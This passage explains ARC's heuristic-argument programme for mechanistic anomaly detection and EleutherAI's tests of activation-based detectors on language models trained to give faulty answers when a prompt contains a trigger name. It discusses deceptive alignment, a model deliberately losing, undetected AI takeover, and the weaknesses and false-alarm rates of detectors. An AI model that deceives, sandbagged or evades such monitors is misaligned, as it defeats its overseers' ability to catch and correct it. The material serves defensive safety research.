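The six properties allow a valid argument to make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues did not think any estimator could prevent this. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

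Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. Xu's example uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the outputs, here 1 or −1, look random. The quantity is the sum of hash(n)/n^1.5 over all n, with a default estimate of 0, and each argument reveals one term. If the first four hashes are +, −, − and +, then

all four terms: 1 − 0.354 − 0.192 + 0.125 = 0.579

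positive terms only: 1 + 0.125 = 1.125

Every statement behind the second figure is true.

With an exponent of 1.5, the possible error is limited, because even if every hash were 1 the sum would be only about 2.61. Christiano and colleagues used exponents between 1/2 and 1. The whole sum then almost certainly has a finite value, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms the estimate already includes, someone can still push it as far as they like in either direction by choosing which terms to cite next. Even in a finite sum of a million terms of equal size, citing only the positive half puts the estimate about 500 standard deviations too high.

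Two searchers, one trying to push the estimate up and the other trying to push it down, may not be evenly matched. Suppose each hash is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is still 0, and the searchers take turns citing a term. Before dividing by the power of n, the upward searcher gains twice as much per term. The downward searcher's terms are twice as common, so they come earlier in the sum and shrink less when divided. For exponents below 1, this advantage is too small to make up the difference, and the estimate goes to infinity.

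Xu would instead give the estimator everything the searcher looked at. To find that terms 1 and 4 are positive, the searcher also had to compute terms 2 and 3. If the estimator gets all four, the estimate is 0.579 regardless of which ones the searcher prefers to cite. The searcher can't know a value before computing it, so if the default was right on average, looking at more terms can't systematically bias the estimate. Xu acknowledged that this works only if the searcher doesn't already know the values. A capable AI might have worked them out earlier, outside the recorded search.

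Filan worried that the plan was circular. He had imagined using an AI to find the arguments, but people need anomaly detection to know whether they can trust that AI. He allowed that this might be a good kind of recursion, in which each step supports the next. Xu said it was not very clear to him how this would turn out. The 2022 paper is somewhat more hopeful, because it reports finding the problem only in badly behaved quantities. It adds that the whole project would be called into question if the problem also affected ordinary ones.

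### Predicting one's own errors

Xu's remedy needs an estimator whose next correction is unpredictable. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to formalize this kind of requirement in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024).

Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it is 78, the true value. Before seeing any of them, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. If it expected 78, it should have answered 78 already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The property, called iterated estimation, is

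G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator also can't predict its error from its estimates of other quantities, as long as those estimates use no extra arguments. Otherwise it could use them to improve its answer.

Christiano and colleagues saw two difficulties. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by a trick, detecting when a question is about its own later estimate and returning its current one. Both properties also concern the estimator's estimates about itself, so they reveal little about what it should output in simple cases.

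They therefore tried a property they called accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a known range of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. For products of related normal variables, they showed that computing an accurate linear estimate is #P-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Their other test was the permanent, a sum of products of entries from a table of numbers. Ordinary regression gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned negative values for tables with only positive entries, much as cumulant propagation does for squares. A more natural estimator avoided this but wasn't accurate. They concluded that the accuracy approach was unlikely to succeed.

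They left open whether iterated estimation and error orthogonality add anything to linearity and respect for proofs, or whether any estimator with the latter two properties could meet the new requirements by the same trick. In October 2024 they still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

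## Applying the idea to trained neural networks

ARC's plan has three steps: define heuristic arguments formally, work out how to detect anomalies with them, and find them for real systems. Researchers can work on all three at once. Xu told Filan that the hardest part was defining heuristic arguments in a way that makes them findable. A definition alone is easy, because one could say that heuristic arguments are proofs, but then nobody could find one for a large network. He thought the plan was unlikely to fail at the step of using the arguments.

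Full success would mean both handling deceptive alignment and eliciting latent knowledge. ARC might get only the in-distribution detector, which would catch at least some deceptive alignment but do little to reveal latent knowledge. This partial result would have surprised Xu, who thought ARC would most likely get nothing but expected it to get both if it got anything. For some months he had been quoting his odds of 1 in 7 over five years, so he suggested four and a half years was now more accurate, which puts the deadline around the start of 2028. Matolcsi later reported that ARC staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, and that his own figure was much lower.

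### Explanations that nobody reads

Interpretability researchers also try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Xu said that if the field produced only mechanistic anomaly detection for powerful models, he would call that a good job. But most interpretability researchers want an account that a person can at least partly follow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network.

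Xu felt closer to work on causal abstraction, in which researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a simpler causal account and test the match by experiment. He said that if this work succeeded, ARC would call the result a heuristic argument. ARC is stricter because it wants explanations that contain no measured values, and more ambitious because it wants them for every kind of computation.

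A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what use an unreadable explanation of a chess program would be. ARC replied that it should let people predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes decided to lose, the predicted chance of winning would fall in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program win when it plays properly. The output would not describe what the program was trying to do. For a possible takeover, people would use the explanation to predict how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. ARC granted that this fails if the AI takes over in a way no investigation would notice, which is the problem the guarded diamond illustrates.

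### How long an explanation has to be

The plan depends on ARC's conjecture that any surprising behaviour has an explanation about as long as a description of the behaviour itself. Filan and Xu discussed an example from physics. A small ball slides down a ramp from a height of 5 metres, with no friction. Its potential energy turns into motion, so its speed at the bottom is

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 5) ≈ 9.9 metres per second

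whatever the shape of the ramp. To prove this for a simulation of every particle, someone would basically have to run the simulation. The energy argument takes one line, and people can revise it by adding the effect of wind. Filan noticed that friction fits the pattern less well. Ignoring it always makes the predicted speed too high, whereas ignoring a correlation can usually make an estimate wrong in either direction. Xu was not sure which assumption of independence, if any, corresponds to "no friction".

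In 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, proposed a version precise enough to prove or refute, which he called a computational no-coincidence principle. His formal example uses reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Some of these circuits have the unusual property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

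With n = 10, there are about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none does is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Neyman conjectured that if a circuit has this property, there is always a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, he conjectured that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept it, while 99% of random circuits have none.

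This conjecture requires less than a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack the property. The advice can also be longer than in Xu's conjecture, since "short" here means at most some fixed power of the circuit's size. Refuting the conjecture would be difficult because it would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open question in complexity theory. If every circuit with the property had a short proof, the program could just check proofs, so a refutation would have to show that some of these circuits have no short proof.

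### Matching random sampling

Even if short explanations always exist, researchers need a way to tell whether they have found a good one. In 2025 ARC settled on the measurable goal of predicting a network's average output from its weights as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

The goal comes from a safety problem in which a second AI classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and engineers want to train the model so that catastrophes almost never happen. They need to know how likely a catastrophe is, but sampling outputs is impractical if the probability is tiny. In ARC's example, the classifier reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the engineers know that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately and multiply the three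 to get 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says this takes roughly 3 million samples, compared with 10¹⁸ for sampling catastrophes directly. Three million is a little optimistic, because with a million samples per condition, there is about a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears and the estimate is zero. Thirty million samples would be enough, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

When a network's average output is estimated by sampling, the expected squared error after N runs is the variance of the output divided by N. Under ARC's "matching sampling principle", every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the time N runs would take. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the default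 estimate is 0, and the estimator tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the structure that links those hundred inputs to the rest.

ARC's post then describes a circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1. Only the first ten bits matter, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation includes the fact that only ten bits matter but not the 49% figure, which has no deeper reason, so the estimator has to find that figure by trying combinations.

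Suppose it has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations. It counts how many give 1 and assumes that half of the other 512 do too. For random circuits of this kind, the typical error is √(512/4)/1,024, or about 1.1 percentage points. Sampling 512 random inputs gives a typical error of √(0.25/512), or about 2.2 points. The explanation halves the error here, and the proportional reduction is larger with time for either more or fewer combinations. With time for all 1,024, the mechanistic answer is exact, while sampling still has a typical error of about 1.6 points.

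An explanation could simply state the average without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input in two, fixes one part at random, and asks for the average over the other. The fixed part has too many possible values for the explanation to list an average for each. ARC also wants to build the explanation while the network trains, using no more than about as much compute as the training. That would roughly double the total compute, which the post calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

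### Random networks first

By late 2025 ARC had mechanistic methods that competed with sampling on several problems involving random quantities, such as the chance that a random logical formula is true. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this to a standard type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron, with random weights. Their method applies a refined form of cumulant propagation layer by layer.

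They proved that for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with the more common ReLU function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which is useful because the safety problem requires a method that works well for rare events.

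The method is weaker on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of relation tracked. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers makes this bound eight times larger. ARC has since launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned, to find better estimates for random networks of width 256, starting with eight hidden layers. Contestants may use sampling if it works best.

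The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so the estimator needs no explanation, and these results don't test the search for explanations. Cumulant propagation also drops higher-order relations, and training can make those the most important ones. ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted after each step of training.

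ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a test. An explanation of one of these models counts as good if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduced. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC replied that it could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

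### Barack, Obama and falling apples

Language models pose another difficulty, because much of what they learn has no explanation inside the network. Matolcsi's example was a model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, so anyone explaining the model has to take the pattern as given. But if they can also take "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, the explanation can't reveal deception.

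ARC's answer at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what matters most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define such a reward. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A reward for deeper explanations might lead the search to use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached any deceptive reasoning.

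One defence in the comments was that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network memorises some facts and compresses others without anyone sorting them in advance, so an explanation trained alongside it might sort them the same way. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because ordinary training keeps whatever improves the model's performance, whereas the explanation has to cover scheming even when it doesn't affect performance.

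The commenter who returned to ARC in 2026 replied that the plan no longer needs this kind of allocation. In a purely computational setting, ARC now aims to explain everything the model has learned. Unstructured details don't take up room in the explanation, because the estimator works them out with extra computing time, as it does with the 49% in the ten-bit circuit. ARC used to think it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation as a fact about a chess model, but it now expects to derive how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning.

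The commenter proposed preferring simple facts about the outside world. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should break it down further. Someone still has to decide which facts about the world to include, and ARC hopes to include roughly those that the AI learned.

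This answers much of Matolcsi's objection by making the first task larger. If one explanation has to cover everything a network has learned, nobody needs to choose what to leave out. But ARC can't yet produce such an explanation for a network with a few hundred parameters. The commenter acknowledged that the changes move the difficulty to the earlier steps, but argued that failure there would at least be easier to recognise.

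### Christiano's two bets

Christiano describes the research as two bets in his statement on returning to lead ARC. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising facts and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, now finds far more complex behaviour, and he hopes it can find the explanations too.

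Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for trained models, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. His estimate is close to Xu's 1 in 7, although Xu's had a fixed deadline. Christiano also wrote that if ARC fails, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

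### Detectors that read activations

Other researchers have built detectors without waiting for explanations. In 2023 Redwood Research published benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. A model reads a story, and the detector has to tell whether a reported measurement matches what happened. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in a 2024 update that detectors based on a network's inner workings did not consistently beat simpler ones.

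In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of detectors for EleutherAI. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice or a similar name, and to use a faulty rule when it contained Bob or a similar name. They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with unfamiliar names.

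Most of the detectors compared the model's activations, the values it computes internally, with those from the trusted cases. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen Bob-like case looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen Alice-like one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector trained only on trusted cases averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. With access to unlabelled test cases as well, the best averages were 0.936 and 0.791. Results varied widely between tasks:

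| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The "best" columns show the detector that turned out to perform best, which nobody could select that way in real use. Llama learned the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, but it never learned it on some other tasks, so there was nothing to detect on those. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

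Even the best average, 0.936, is far below what is needed to detect rare attacks. If the scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that average could catch 86% of the bad cases while flagging 14% of the good ones. If one case in a million is bad, that means about 160,000 false alarms for each bad case caught.

These results also bear on Xu's 2023 remark that strong simple baselines make progress on anomaly detection hard to measure. He worried that people could solve a test by retraining or by other methods that would not work in more complicated settings. The first version of the quirky test had such a shortcut, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, scores fell or did not improve on every task but one.

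Simple methods also did about as well as elaborate ones. On Llama, a basic measure of distance between activations gave almost the same pattern of scores (a correlation of 0.99) as a count of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler parts. A test on which both do equally well can't show whether the elaborate method is an improvement.

But the simple baselines did not do well on every task. When Mistral was asked whether one sentence follows from another, a detector that looked for outliers among the activations scored 0.513, barely above chance. The same outlier test scored 0.957 when Johnston and colleagues applied it to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Those estimates are much cruder than the explanations ARC wants, but they are closer to a description of mechanism than raw activations are. On most other tasks the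 estimates gave no such advantage, and combining them with activations did not raise the average score.
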